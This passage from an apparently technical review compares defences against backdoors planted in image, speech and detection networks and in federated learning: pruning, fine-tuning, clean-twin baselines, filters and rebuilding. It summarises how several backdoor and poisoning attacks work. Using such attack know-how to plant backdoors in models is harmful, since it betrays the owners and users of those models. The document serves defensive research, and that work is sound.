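Pruning did no better on object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and label each one. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three detectors. Some made the detector mislabel any object that carried the trigger, and others made it overlook the object.

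They varied the pruning threshold from 10% to 90%. Against the mislabelling backdoors, ASR fell below 50% only at thresholds above 50%, 60% or 70%, depending on the detector, and by then performance on clean images had deteriorated severely. The detectors became no better at finding triggered objects and labelling them correctly, and they stopped giving the attacker's label only because they were failing at detection in general. The other backdoors aim to make the detector overlook triggered objects, so their ASR rose as pruning increased and the detectors missed more objects.

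Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for speech in *DRL-CLBA*. Their clean-label attack hides the trigger in the audio and alters the poisoned examples until the network's internal features for them resemble those of triggered recordings. On two networks that recognise spoken digits, the attack success rate (ASR) was 91% and 93% before any defence. Pruning lowered ASR and clean accuracy together, and above a pruning rate of 0.6 the two declined almost identically. (The paper gives the rates as 0.1% to 0.9%, but these are probably fractions, since removing less than 1% of a network would hardly ruin it.) The results appear only in a graph, so it is hard to tell how much of the backdoor a defender could have removed with only a small loss of accuracy.

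### A backdoor made from what the model needs

An attacker who controls the weights can build a backdoor out of something the model can't spare. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) describe such an attack in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. Any network that can tell two classes apart must represent the difference between them in its internal activations. Their attack amplifies the network's response to that difference and uses a trigger that imitates the difference.

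They tested 16 combinations of network, image dataset and class pair, and stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 5%. After pruning, the attack success rate was between 44% and 100%, and above 70% in 14 of the 16 cases.

Those figures overstate how much of a backdoor survived. The triggers imitate real differences between classes, so they also fooled the clean models, in 0% to 96% of attempts depending on the case. The table shows the five cases where the trigger fooled the clean model less than 30% of the time. Eggen and colleagues separately tested clipping, which forces every weight into a limited range.

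| Case | Clean model | Backdoored model | After pruning | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, blood cells | 19% | 96% | 100% | 73% |
| ResNet-18, tissue | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% |
| Vision Transformer, blood cells, first pair | 0% | 89% | 75% | 92% |
| Vision Transformer, blood cells, second pair | 25% | 98% | 44% | 78% |
| Vision Transformer, tissue | 28% | 87% | 96% | 87% |

Pruning removed most of the added success in only one of these cases, and in three it made the trigger more effective. This is better evidence for shared neurons than the speech or spiking results, because the attack uses a feature that the model needs by design. A federated attacker may not be able to do the same, because Eggen and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the whole model for a customer. A malicious client changes the weights only through the average, unless it manages to replace the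 model outright.

### What separates the failures from the successes

Pruning sometimes works. It completely removed Liu and colleagues' sunglasses backdoor, and pruning by the newer rankings (ANP, CLP and RNP) removed most of the backdoors in the CIFAR-10 tests from the papers that introduced these rankings.

The type of trigger might explain part of the difference, because a few dedicated neurons can easily detect a fixed patch of pixels but may not be able to detect a change of timing across a whole recording. The trigger can't be the only factor, though, because Wu and colleagues used the same one for every pair of digits, and pruning removed the backdoor for some pairs and left it almost intact for others.

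The spiking and speech attacks both used clean-label poisoning. That can't explain the object detector results, because those attacks did not keep the original labels. Also, ANP removed most of a clean-label backdoor on CIFAR-10.

A network that is large for its task has spare neurons where a backdoor could stay separate, but training does not necessarily put it there, so pruning can fail even in a large network. The convolutional network that Riaño and colleagues trained on N-MNIST had 17 million weights for recognising ten digits, with 2,048 neurons in the pruned layer, and pruning left its ASR unchanged. Pruning also left the ASR unchanged in the transformer, whose pruned layer had only 128 neurons.

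A shortage of clean data doesn't explain the failures either. The spiking tests used 2,000 clean samples, four times as many as ANP and RNP needed. A federated server may have no clean samples, so its results could be worse.

How the studies ranked neurons for pruning is a more promising explanation. None of the four tried ANP, CLP or RNP, and the spiking, detection and speech tests all used the method from Fine-Pruning, which removes dormant neurons. Three of the papers also introduce a new attack and the fourth a competing defence, so the researchers had little reason to make pruning work as well as it could. All four studies used centrally trained models.

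### Better signals, single weights and fine-tuning

Supporters of pruning can argue that the backdoor neurons were separable and that ranking neurons by dormancy failed to find them. This was true of the feature-collision backdoor in the RNP tests, which, like the speech attack, works by matching internal features. Fine-Pruning hardly affected it, while RNP removed almost all of it and lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points. A suitable set of neurons therefore existed, at least for a defender willing to accept that loss. Whether the speech networks have such a set will remain unknown until someone tries a better ranking on them.

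Another reply is that neurons are too large a unit to prune. Some of a neuron's incoming weights may serve clean images while others serve the trigger. Pruning the neuron removes both, but a defender who could identify the trigger's weights could remove only those. Fang and Chen's federated attack suggests that this matters, because it survived neuron pruning even though it hides the backdoor in the weights least important to the normal task.

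In the table above, clipping alone reduced ResNet-18's ASR on tissue images from 88% to 35%, close to the clean model's 27%, whereas pruning alone raised it to 99%. Wu and colleagues removed two backdoors on Fashion-MNIST by zeroing extreme weights after pruning had failed. But clipping did not lower the Vision Transformer's ASR on the same images, so adjusting individual weights does not always remove a backdoor.

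Riaño and colleagues may also have made Fine-Pruning look weaker than it is by leaving out its fine-tuning step, which they expected to restore clean accuracy but not to remove the backdoor. Liu and colleagues had found that fine-tuning was what removed a backdoor that shared neurons with clean inputs. However, fine-tuning was not enough in the speech tests. After 40 passes over the data, the attack success rate was still about 60% on one network and above 65% on the other.

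Dunnett and colleagues compared several treatments on the same detectors, using 500 clean photographs or 100 clean images of traffic signs. Their own method, adversarial fine-tuning, slightly alters an object in a clean image until the detector mislabels or misses it, then trains the detector to get that object right. This is meant to find weaknesses like the one the trigger exploits, without knowing the trigger. The table gives medians over all the attacks and detectors, first for the share of clean performance kept and then for ASR.

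| Treatment | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 72% / 96.7% | 102% / 87.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% / 94.5% | 105% / 72.2% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 97% / 94.7% | 107% / 74.7% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 90% / 16.3% | 91% / 3.7% |

Pruning before fine-tuning did not help. Adversarial fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, and one version brought the ASR on traffic signs down to 8.1% with no loss of clean performance. It worked less well against backdoors that hide objects. With the version in the table, Dunnett and colleagues still measured an ASR of 38% on photographs and 25% on traffic signs.

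These results show that a defender can suppress a backdoor without ruining the model even when dormancy pruning can't. But they don't support the separability assumption, because fine-tuning can change neurons that the backdoor and the clean task share, so it may succeed even in a model with no neurons to spare. Fine-tuning also requires clean data or the help of clients, who may include the attackers.

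### An experiment that would decide

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves have something that a defender lacks, which is the trigger. They could use it to search directly for the best neurons to remove. As in ANP, each of the *n* neurons gets a mask between 0 and 1, but the researchers would now choose the masks by solving

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\; L_{\text{clean}}(m)+\lambda\,L_{\text{trigger}}(m)$$

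where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on clean images, $L_{\text{trigger}}$ is the loss on triggered images with their true labels, and λ sets the balance between them. They would then zero the neurons with the lowest masks, leave every other weight unchanged, and measure clean accuracy and ASR on new images. A second search would put a mask on every single weight.

Suppose dormancy pruning has already failed on a model. The two searches would point to different explanations.

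| Best neurons | Best weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the backdoor | Remove the backdoor | The backdoor has neurons the model can spare, and dormancy missed them |
| Fail | Remove the backdoor | The neurons are shared, but some of their connections serve only the trigger |
| Fail | Fail | The backdoor relies on connections the model needs, so a defender has to retrain them |

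If the search finds the set of neurons that the assumption requires, then the assumption holds for that model. A failed search would be weaker evidence, since it could have missed a good set. The search should also cover every layer, because a backdoor with its own neurons early in the network could look shared in the last layer.

The same searches could test the possible causes one at a time. Two networks could have the same design, data and trigger, and differ only in whether the poisoned examples have false or true labels. If pruning the best neurons found removed the backdoor only from the network with false labels, that would support Riaño and colleagues' explanation. Widening the layers while keeping everything else fixed would test the effect of spare capacity. Tests for federated learning should also introduce the backdoor through a few clients' updates after honest training has begun,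 because by then the model may already be using many of its neurons for the clean task.

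## How to measure the clean accuracy that removal costs

Whether a backdoor is separable depends on how much clean accuracy the defender will give up, and therefore on which model is the baseline for measuring the loss. Researchers usually use the backdoored model as the baseline and subtract its clean accuracy after the defence from its clean accuracy before. But poisoning may already have lowered the baseline accuracy, and many defences make any model less accurate, with or without a backdoor.

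In tests by Abad and colleagues, ResNet-18 reached a clean accuracy of 76.9% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, when it was trained without an attack. With a BadNets backdoor, its average clean accuracy was 68.5%. If a defence brought the backdoored network to 70%, the result would be 1.5 points above that average and 6.9 points below the network trained without an attack. Neither difference measures the defence's own effect on the model's accuracy.

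### The never-poisoned twin

Xu and colleagues propose a control in which they train a second model in the same way as the first but without the poison, then apply the same defence to both. They call the accuracy that the unpoisoned model loses the "tare", after the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts.

Let *P* and *P*′ be the backdoored model's clean accuracy before and after the defence, and *T* and *T*′ the twin's. Then

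- reported cost = *P* − *P*′
- tare = *T* − *T*′
- interaction = (*P* − *P*′) − (*T* − *T*′)
- final gap = *T*′ − *P*′ = interaction + (*T* − *P*)

The next table gives the four accuracies for fine-pruning against BadNets on CIFAR-10, averaged over eleven training runs. The accuracies after pruning are calculated from the losses that Xu and colleagues report.

| | Before | After | Loss in points |
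|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 91.64% | 91.86% | −0.22 |
| Twin | 93.71% | 92.66% | 1.05 |
| Twin's lead | 2.07 | 0.80 | |

Fine-pruning slightly raises the backdoored model's clean accuracy, but it lowers that of the model's backdoor-free twin by about a percentage point. Testing only the backdoored model would miss this loss.

The interaction is −0.22 − 1.05 = −1.27 points. The backdoored model may have regained this accuracy because it lost its backdoor, or because it started two points lower and had more to gain from the retraining that follows pruning. Xu and colleagues tested the second explanation on models that had no backdoor but started with lower accuracy, either because a few of their training examples had wrong labels or because they were trained on less data. When these models started a little over a point behind, the interaction was −0.65 points for those with wrong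 labels and +0.25 for those with less data, though the second figure could be zero. A low start can therefore produce an interaction by itself, and the size of that interaction depends on what caused the low start, so Xu and colleagues print the tare beside the reported cost but don't subtract it.

The twin also has to be clean. They built most of their twins with *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under the same settings. Its software doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so they poisoned ten of the 50,000 training images and accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. For an attack called Blended, which lays a transparent image over the whole picture, ten poisoned images raised the ASR to about 13%, so they had to use one image instead. Tares from twins with no poisoned images were within 0.35 points of the others.

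### What the defences cost a clean model

The table below gives results for seven defences against BadNets. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images, and the defender had clean examples equal to 5% of the training set. NAD trains the model to match the internal activations of a fine-tuned copy, while SAU and I-BAU are designed to make the model unlearn the backdoor.

| Defence | Loss on the backdoored model | Loss on the twin |
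|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

These are averages over the runs in which the defence brought the ASR to 5% or less. Every defence did so in all eleven runs except Neural Cleanse, which did so in eight. An eighth defence, ABL, lowered the twin's clean accuracy by 33.2 points. ABL assumes that the examples the model learned most easily are poisoned and makes the model unlearn them, so a twin unlearns clean examples.

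The second column matters to a defender who doesn't know whether a model contains a backdoor. If the probability that it does is *p*, the expected loss is

$$(1-p)\times\text{tare}+p\times\text{reported cost}$$

At *p* = 5%, that is 0.17 points for fine-tuning and 0.99 for fine-pruning. Fine-pruning loses less accuracy than fine-tuning only when *p* exceeds about 43%, although it would look better at any probability if judged on the reported losses alone. Xu and colleagues found four pairs of defences whose order changed in this way on BadNets. None of these reversals held on Blended or on WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, so the order of any two defences may depend on the attack.

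A small loss of accuracy is of no use if the backdoor survives. Fine-tuning, NAD and fine-pruning each removed BadNets in all eleven runs. Xu and colleagues then applied the three defences separately to 23 models with one of four other backdoors (Blended, LF, FTrojanNN and Refool), and only 1 of the 69 attempts brought the ASR to 5% or less. On Blended, the average ASR was 87.5% after fine-tuning, 67.6% after NAD and 13.0% after fine-pruning. Fine-pruning still lowered the accuracy of the clean twins for these attacks by about one point, even though it rarely met the 5% standard on the backdoored models.

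### A threshold that no defender could choose

ANP's loss of 2.49 points depends on test images that carry the attacker's trigger, which a defender doesn't have. BackdoorBench's code tries many thresholds for ANP's masks, discards any that lower clean accuracy by more than a tenth, and picks the one with the lowest ASR on these images.

This rule barely prunes a model that has no backdoor. The twins' ASR was under 1% before any pruning, so the threshold depended on chance differences of a few images. One twin lost no clean accuracy and another lost 8.84 points. When Xu and colleagues chose the threshold without using the ASR, the twins' average loss from ANP rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points on BadNets and from 1.78 to 6.79 on WaNet.

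They also tried a rule that a defender could follow in practice, on ResNet-18 models they had trained with their own code. They pruned as far as possible while losing no more than two points of accuracy on the defender's clean data. Under this rule, ANP lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, but the average ASR was still 51%, and only 3 of 14 models met the 5% standard. Pruning a fixed 20% of the neurons removed the backdoor from 5 of 8 models, but it lowered accuracy by 7.7 points and ruined two of the eight. ANP did far better in Wu and Wang's original tests, which used one fixed mask threshold for every attack. The gap suggests that a threshold tuned on one team's models may not work on another's.

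### The amount of clean data

Fine-pruning ends with further training on clean examples, so the clean accuracy it loses depends on how many of those examples the defender has. Xu and colleagues measured this loss on ten ResNet-18 models that had never been backdoored. They pruned 30% of the channels in most layers, then trained for ten passes over the clean data. The fine-tuning column shows the accuracy lost from training without pruning.

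| Share of training set | Clean images | Loss from fine-pruning | Loss from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 3.79 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 2.17 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1.72 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 1.21 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 0.28 | −0.08 |

Ten passes over 500 images give a network a hundredth of the training that ten passes over 50,000 would, so it has little chance to recover from pruning. The accuracy lost to this shortage of training grows with the amount pruned. Removing 60% of a clean network's channels lowered its accuracy by 27.8 points when it was retrained on 1% of the data, and by 1.1 points when it was retrained on all of it.

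Xu and colleagues compared these losses with the headline results of five papers that each introduced a backdoor defence. Four of the papers report losses of 0.2 to 3.6 points, and the fifth reports a gain of 0.86. On models with no backdoor, changing only the amount of clean data moved fine-pruning's loss across nearly all of the range from 0.2 to 3.6. A reader therefore can't compare losses from two papers without knowing how much clean data each team used. Wu and Wang gave ANP 500 clean images, while BackdoorBench allows 2,500.

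Fine-tuning with 500 images lost little clean accuracy because it barely changed the model. It also removed none of the ten backdoors, whereas it removed all ten with the full training set. If a federated server has any clean data, its situation is likely to match the top of this table, where fine-pruning loses a lot of clean accuracy and fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoors.

### When a defence seems to improve the model

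Some published tables show accuracy rising after a backdoor is removed. Xu and colleagues traced several of these gains to the schedule for the learning rate, the size of the step the model takes at each update. Training normally finishes with small steps so the model can settle. BackdoorBench trains for 100 passes through the data and shrinks the steps gradually, but for three of its sixteen attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware) the configuration file schedules the first reduction for pass 100, when training is already over. The original versions of these attacks used the same schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 passes.

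The resulting models are undertrained, so a defence that includes more training improves them. Xu and colleagues checked this by swapping only the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The last column shows the twin's average loss of clean accuracy across fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, where a negative value means accuracy rose.

| Attack | Learning rate | Twin before defence | Loss from fine-pruning | Average loss |
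|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (original) | 91.50% | −1.68 | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Falls | 94.18% | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| BadNets | Falls (original) | 93.71% | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| BadNets | Never falls | 91.09% | −1.95 | −2.08 |

The sign of the loss followed the schedule in 131 of 132 individual comparisons. Fine-tuning shows why. It took the BadNets twin from 93.71% to 93.58% and the WaNet twin from 91.50% to 93.49%, so both ended at nearly the same level. If a defence brings every model to about the same level *L*, then

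$$\text{cost}\approx\text{accuracy before the defence}-L$$

and a poor starting model makes the defence look good. Not every defence has such a level. I-BAU didn't, and fine-pruning lost its own on CIFAR-100.

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that cite BackdoorBench and propose a defence, and found two whose claims that removal doesn't reduce clean accuracy depended on the undertrained models. One of the two, the CGD paper, reported that its defence raised accuracy on WaNet by 3.4 points. When Xu and colleagues reran the CGD code, an otherwise identical model that had never been poisoned gained 2.43 points under the original schedule and lost 0.41 under the corrected one.

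This problem hardly affects rankings of defences against a single attack, because the defences all start from the same model. It matters when someone interprets a gain on its own or averages gains over several attacks.

### Why success needs a floor on accuracy

BackdoorBench's developers combine the two measures into one score, the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\big[\max(0,\Delta\text{ASR})-\max(0,\Delta\text{CA})+1\big]$$

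ΔASR and ΔCA are the falls in attack success rate and clean accuracy, written as fractions. A defence that lowers the ASR from 98% to 2% and clean accuracy by 2 points scores ½(0.96 − 0.02 + 1) = 0.97. If clean accuracy rises by 3 points instead, the accuracy term is zero and the score is 0.98, the same as if accuracy had not changed. The score therefore does not show the suspicious accuracy gains on undertrained models. Using accuracies from the public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found such hidden gains in 13 of 15 results for the three attacks with undertrained models, and in none of 25 results for five attacks with properly trained models.

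The score is also too high for destructive defences. If a defence reduces a ten-class model to guessing, so that clean accuracy falls from 93% to 10% and the ASR from 98% to 10%, it scores ½(0.88 − 0.83 + 1) = 0.525. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, although it leaves the owner with a model that works on ordinary inputs.

Xu and colleagues rule out such cases by limiting the loss of clean accuracy to 20 points. They had seen the need for a limit when an early version of their ANP code produced models with 10% clean accuracy that passed the test based on ASR alone. Robust accuracy, a third measure in BackdoorBench, is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their original class. It would also expose such failures, because a model that guesses scores badly on it.

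Researchers should also test the model before applying the defence. In 3 of 11 WaNet runs, the attack reached a success rate of only 37% to 75%, while clean accuracy was normal. Someone who tested a defence on just one of these models could conclude that it had removed a backdoor that the attack had never fully implanted.

### Common practice, and how far the twin results reach

Few researchers run such checks. In the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, attack success was the most common measure at AI conferences, where about 65% of defences came with a figure for it. Only about 48% came with clean accuracy. At security conferences the shares were about 80% and 39%. Most papers didn't discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor, and Abad and colleagues recommend that researchers always report it. (Their introduction says that researchers almost never test against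 informed attackers, but by their own count about 58% of the defences consider one.)

Abad and colleagues also ran defences on clean models. Over four networks on CIFAR-100, the average accuracy was about 80% with no defence, 68.3% after NAD and 39.6% after I-BAU. On ImageNet-1K, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, accuracy after NAD was 0.1%, no better than guessing, but on CIFAR-10 NAD had lowered the BadNets twin's accuracy by only a third of a percentage point. They used every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. Some averages also omit runs that failed. Even so, a small loss on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of a small loss elsewhere.

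The twin experiments of Xu and colleagues support only limited conclusions because all their image tests used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and a few convolutional networks. Most of the results come from one benchmark's code, and results from their own code sometimes differed. With the same fine-tuning settings, they removed BadNets from all eleven of the benchmark's models but from only one of their own eight. Their work is a recent preprint, and they report that several predictions they wrote down in advance failed. They didn't test an informed attacker. They also trained every model centrally, so the figures can't be carried over to federated learning.

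The method is easier to apply elsewhere. Researchers who plant a backdoor can always train the same model without it. Someone who has only the backdoored model can substitute a clean model trained by the same recipe. This substitution gave average errors of 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and SAU. The errors were larger than 1.5 points for ANP, I-BAU and Neural Cleanse, so a single substitute isn't enough for those methods.

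### The matching baseline for discarding

For federated pruning, the twin is a model that the same clients train honestly and the server then prunes. Fang and Chen applied the pruning protocol without an attack and measured an accuracy loss of 8.4 points on CIFAR-10.

A filter works during training, so its twin has to be a complete training run. The clients who would have attacked stay in the group but send honest updates, and the server applies the same filter in every round. Removing them from the run instead would also change the amount of data. The filter's own cost is

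$$\text{CA}(\text{FedAvg, no attack})-\text{CA}(\text{filter, no attack})$$

Some published studies report results without an attack. *Defending the Edge* does so for several defences on evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data. The table also gives results under a BadNets attack, with clean accuracy first and attack success rate (ASR) second. RLR is another federated defence.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no attack | Under attack |
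|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 88.2% / 94.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 87.1% | 76.3% / 88.4% |
| FLAME | 87.9% | 85.3% / 12.5% |
| RLR | 79.3% | 76.2% / 2.2% |

RLR nearly stopped the backdoor, but it lowered clean accuracy by 12.0 points under attack, and most of that loss (9.5 points) occurred even with no attacker present. Multi-Krum, by contrast, lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points without an attack and 11.9 with one, perhaps because the malicious updates changed which honest clients the filter rejected. FLAME's loss also grew under attack, from 0.8 to 3.0 points. A run without an attack is therefore a necessary baseline for a filter, but it predicts the loss under attack poorly, so both measurements are needed.

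Evenly distributed data are also the easiest case for a filter. The baseline should use the same division of data as the attacked run and include accuracy for each class, because an average can hide a loss like the one in the truck example.

A gain in accuracy is hard to interpret without a no-attack run. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) presents CLIP-Fed, a defence that uses a model pretrained on images and text. On unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data under a BadNets attack, clean accuracy was 78.5% with no defence and 82.4% with CLIP-Fed, while the ASR fell from 97.0% to 2.2%. The extra 3.9 points may come from removing the attack's influence or from the pretrained model, which would also benefit an honest federation. Running CLIP-Fed with no attacker would separate the two effects.

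### The matching baseline for rebuilding

A rebuilt model learns from fewer clients than the original, so comparing the two isn't fair. The right baseline is a model trained from scratch on exactly the clients that remain. Machine unlearning researchers, who try to remove the influence of chosen examples from a model, use the same kind of baseline to judge whether the removal worked. Cao and colleagues built their evaluation of FedRecover around this baseline, and Zhao and colleagues also report it, so studies of rebuilding already include the control that most work on pruning lacks.

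But this comparison leaves out the cost of wrongly excluding honest clients, because both models lack their data. To count that loss as well, researchers need a third model, trained by all the clients with nobody attacking:

$$\text{CA}_{\text{all}}-\text{CA}_{\text{rebuilt}}=(\text{CA}_{\text{all}}-\text{CA}_{\text{scratch}})+(\text{CA}_{\text{scratch}}-\text{CA}_{\text{rebuilt}})$$

Suppose clean accuracy is 90% for the model trained by everyone, 85% for the model trained from scratch without most of the truck owners, and 84% for the rebuilt model. The rebuilt model is one point below the model trained from scratch, but six points below the model trained by everyone. Five of those six points are lost by excluding the accused clients, so a better way of estimating updates would not recover them.

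## Pruning, discarding and rebuilding compared on the same terms

Pruning, discarding and rebuilding differ in what they require and in how much they reduce accuracy. In the table, "pruning" means pruning the finished model and "rebuilding" means FedRecover.

| | Pruning | Discarding | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | After training | In every round, before averaging | After someone has identified the malicious clients |
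| Must the server name the culprits? | No | It must pick out suspicious updates each round | Yes |
| Clean data | Usually a few hundred examples, or reports from clients | Usually none | None |
| Individual updates | Not needed | Needed in each round | Needed, and stored for all rounds |
| Work for clients | None, or a round of reports, plus about ten rounds if they fine-tune the model | No extra training | About 11% of the original rounds |
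| Work for the server | Repeated accuracy checks on one model | Comparing all the updates in every round | Up to 200 GB of storage in the original tests, and an estimate per client in most rounds |
| If malicious clients stay | They can falsify reports and restore the backdoor in later training | The filter has to catch them every time they take part | They can attack the exact rounds, and their stored updates feed the estimates |

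CLP and FLTrust are exceptions. CLP is a pruning method that needs no data, while FLTrust, a filter that weights each update by its agreement with one the server computes itself, needs clean examples. Rebuilding also requires the honest clients to still be available, and months after training they may not be.

### What secure aggregation rules out

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but no single update. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C want to change a weight by 2, 3 and 10. A and B share the number 7, A and C share 4, and B and C share 9. The server receives

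- 2 + 7 + 4 = 13 from A;
- 3 − 7 + 9 = 5 from B;
- 10 − 4 − 9 = −3 from C.

These add up to 15, the correct total, but the server can't tell that C sent an unusually large update.

If the server cannot see individual updates, it cannot run Krum, FLAME or the multi-metric filter in their ordinary form. It also cannot compute the median or trimmed mean, which require sorting the clients' values, or use FedRecover, Crab or FAUN, which require stored individual updates. Train-from-scratch remains possible if the server can identify the malicious clients in some other way, such as from malware found on their devices.

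Secure aggregation does not affect pruning of the finished model. Even the ranking vote of Wu and colleagues could run under it, since the server needs only the average rank of each channel. But the server could no longer check that each rank lies between 1 and the number of channels. If one client in ten reported a rank of 5,000 for the backdoor's channel, that channel's average would rise by about 500, which is the kind of manipulation ranks were supposed to prevent.

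Some systems try to filter updates while keeping them private. *PVBRF-ID* (2026) does this for a model that detects attacks on oilfield computer networks. Its filter didn't stop a backdoor that made the model label attack traffic as normal. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100%, the same as with plain averaging, because the malicious updates were small and closely aligned with the server's reference. Clipping or noise alone left the ASR at 99%. Clipping the updates, adding moderate noise and clipping the total lowered the ASR to 15%, while the macro-F1 score, which gives every class equal weight, fell from 0.708 to 0.680. A trimmed mean lowered the ASR further, to 5.4%. Multi-Krum stopped the backdoor in about half of ten runs and failed completely in the rest.

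Secure aggregation also doesn't protect against a malicious server. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found that such a server can extract information about the clients' data from the combined updates, and standard protocols don't stop it from altering the final model. Discarding and rebuilding don't help in this case because the server carries them out, but whoever receives the model could still prune it.

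### Pruning a suspicious update instead of rejecting it

Even a perfect filter can do harm if the malicious clients hold data that the others lack. Lee, Shin and colleagues tested this in the 2025 version of *DeTrigger*. They trained an MNIST model with five honest clients and five attackers, and gave the attackers most of the images of the digits 7, 8 and 9. They compared plain averaging with an "oracle" server that knew who the attackers were and rejected all their updates.

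| | Accuracy on 0–6 | Accuracy on 7–9 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 97.8% | 90.1% | 50.3% |
| Oracle | 97.8% | 37.5% | 2.0% |

DeTrigger is meant to keep what the attackers' updates contribute to the ordinary task and remove only the backdoor. It does this before averaging, so the server needs access to each client's individual model.

The server first tries to reconstruct the trigger. It passes a few clean images through a client's model and calculates, for each class, which pixel changes would push the prediction towards that class. These pixels vary from image to image if the model is clean, but the trigger's pixels recur if it is backdoored, so they stand out when the server averages over the images. The server keeps the strongest pixels, pastes the resulting pattern into the images and repeats the calculation to refine it.

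Next, it measures how scattered the pattern is by its total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(x)=\sum_{i,j}|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|+|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|$$

A two-by-two block of pixels with value 1 on a background of zeros has a total variation of 8, while the same four pixels scattered separately have 16. Many triggers are compact patches, so a low value is a reason to suspect a model. The server tests a suspected model by pasting the pattern into clean images and checking whether the model's prediction switches to the attacker's class. It also tries each confirmed pattern on the other clients' models.

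The server then feeds the pattern to each backdoored model, finds the weights with the largest gradients and sets them to zero. Finally, it averages these pruned models with the rest.

In the main experiments, 25 of 100 clients were malicious, the data was non-IID (α = 0.5), and ten clients took part in each round. The trigger was a red square. The table shows how much backdoor accuracy and clean accuracy fell after pruning. CNN is a small network with two convolutional layers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs than CIFAR-10.

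| Dataset and network | Fall in backdoor accuracy | Fall in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 87.7% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, CNN | 98.9% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 3.9% |
| STL-10, ResNet-18 | 97.6% | 2.1% |

With eight different triggers on the small CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell by 5.8% to 12.3%. Lee and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, which is hard to accept in this case.

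The DeTrigger paper also compares its method with Krum, Multi-Krum, FLTrust, the median and the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. DeTrigger had the best balance of clean accuracy and attack success rate, and higher clean accuracy than the oracle. But the results for the other five defenses appear only as points on a graph, so the size of DeTrigger's lead is uncertain. The paper advertises DeTrigger as up to 251 times as fast as older methods, based on a comparison with Neural Cleanse. Krum was slightly faster than DeTrigger, which took 0.71 seconds to check 50 models.

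DeTrigger worked with as few as ten clean images. In a test on traffic signs, wrongly pruning an honest client's model did little visible damage, which is an advantage over rejecting the client. However, all the triggers were patches or simple patterns. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker could avoid detection by choosing a trigger with high total variation. They suggest adjusting the threshold but didn't test such an attack.

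### Pruning and filters under the same attacks

Ding and colleagues compared FLAIN, which reverses weight updates instead of zeroing them, with ordinary pruning and several filters. They used ten clients, four of them malicious. The table shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), averaged over three target classes on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Even data, one full trigger | Non-IID data, trigger split among attackers |
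|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% / 97.3% | 79.1% / 94.5% |
| Krum | 76.8% / 91.7% | 34.9% / 14.0% |
| Median | 83.3% / 97.2% | 73.3% / 93.4% |
| FLTrust | 73.7% / 91.5% | 66.6% / 74.3% |
| Multi-metric filter | 84.4% / 96.3% | 69.9% / 18.7% |
| Pruning | 83.0% / 54.6% | 73.6% / 86.7% |
| FLAIN | 83.7% / 0.1% | 76.0% / 1.8% |

Pruning stopped more attacks than the multi-metric filter on evenly distributed data, but the filter did much better on non-IID data. Ding and colleagues write that the other methods nearly failed on non-IID CIFAR-10, while the filter lowered the attack success rate to 5.1% for one of the three targets. Because they changed both the attack and the data, it isn't clear which change reversed the ranking.

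The dataset matters as much. On non-IID MNIST data, pruning left an average attack success rate of 0.1%, compared with 45.4% for the multi-metric filter. So even within one paper, neither pruning nor filtering is consistently better.

Four attackers out of ten is also a hard test for a filter. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues varied the number of attackers among 20 clients. On CIFAR-10, the multi-metric filter worked well when fewer than 20% of the clients were malicious and got worse above that. On MNIST, pruning was almost unaffected as the malicious share rose from 10% to 50%. Pruning doesn't require most updates to come from honest clients, although it still depends on where the backdoor is in the network.

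### The missing test against FedRecover

Nobody appears to have published a test of adaptive pruning and FedRecover on the same backdoored federated model. Cao and colleagues compared FedRecover with fine-tuning but left out methods for removing backdoors from centrally trained models, partly because some need clean data that a federated server usually lacks. Zhao and colleagues compared FedRecover only with other recovery methods and retraining.

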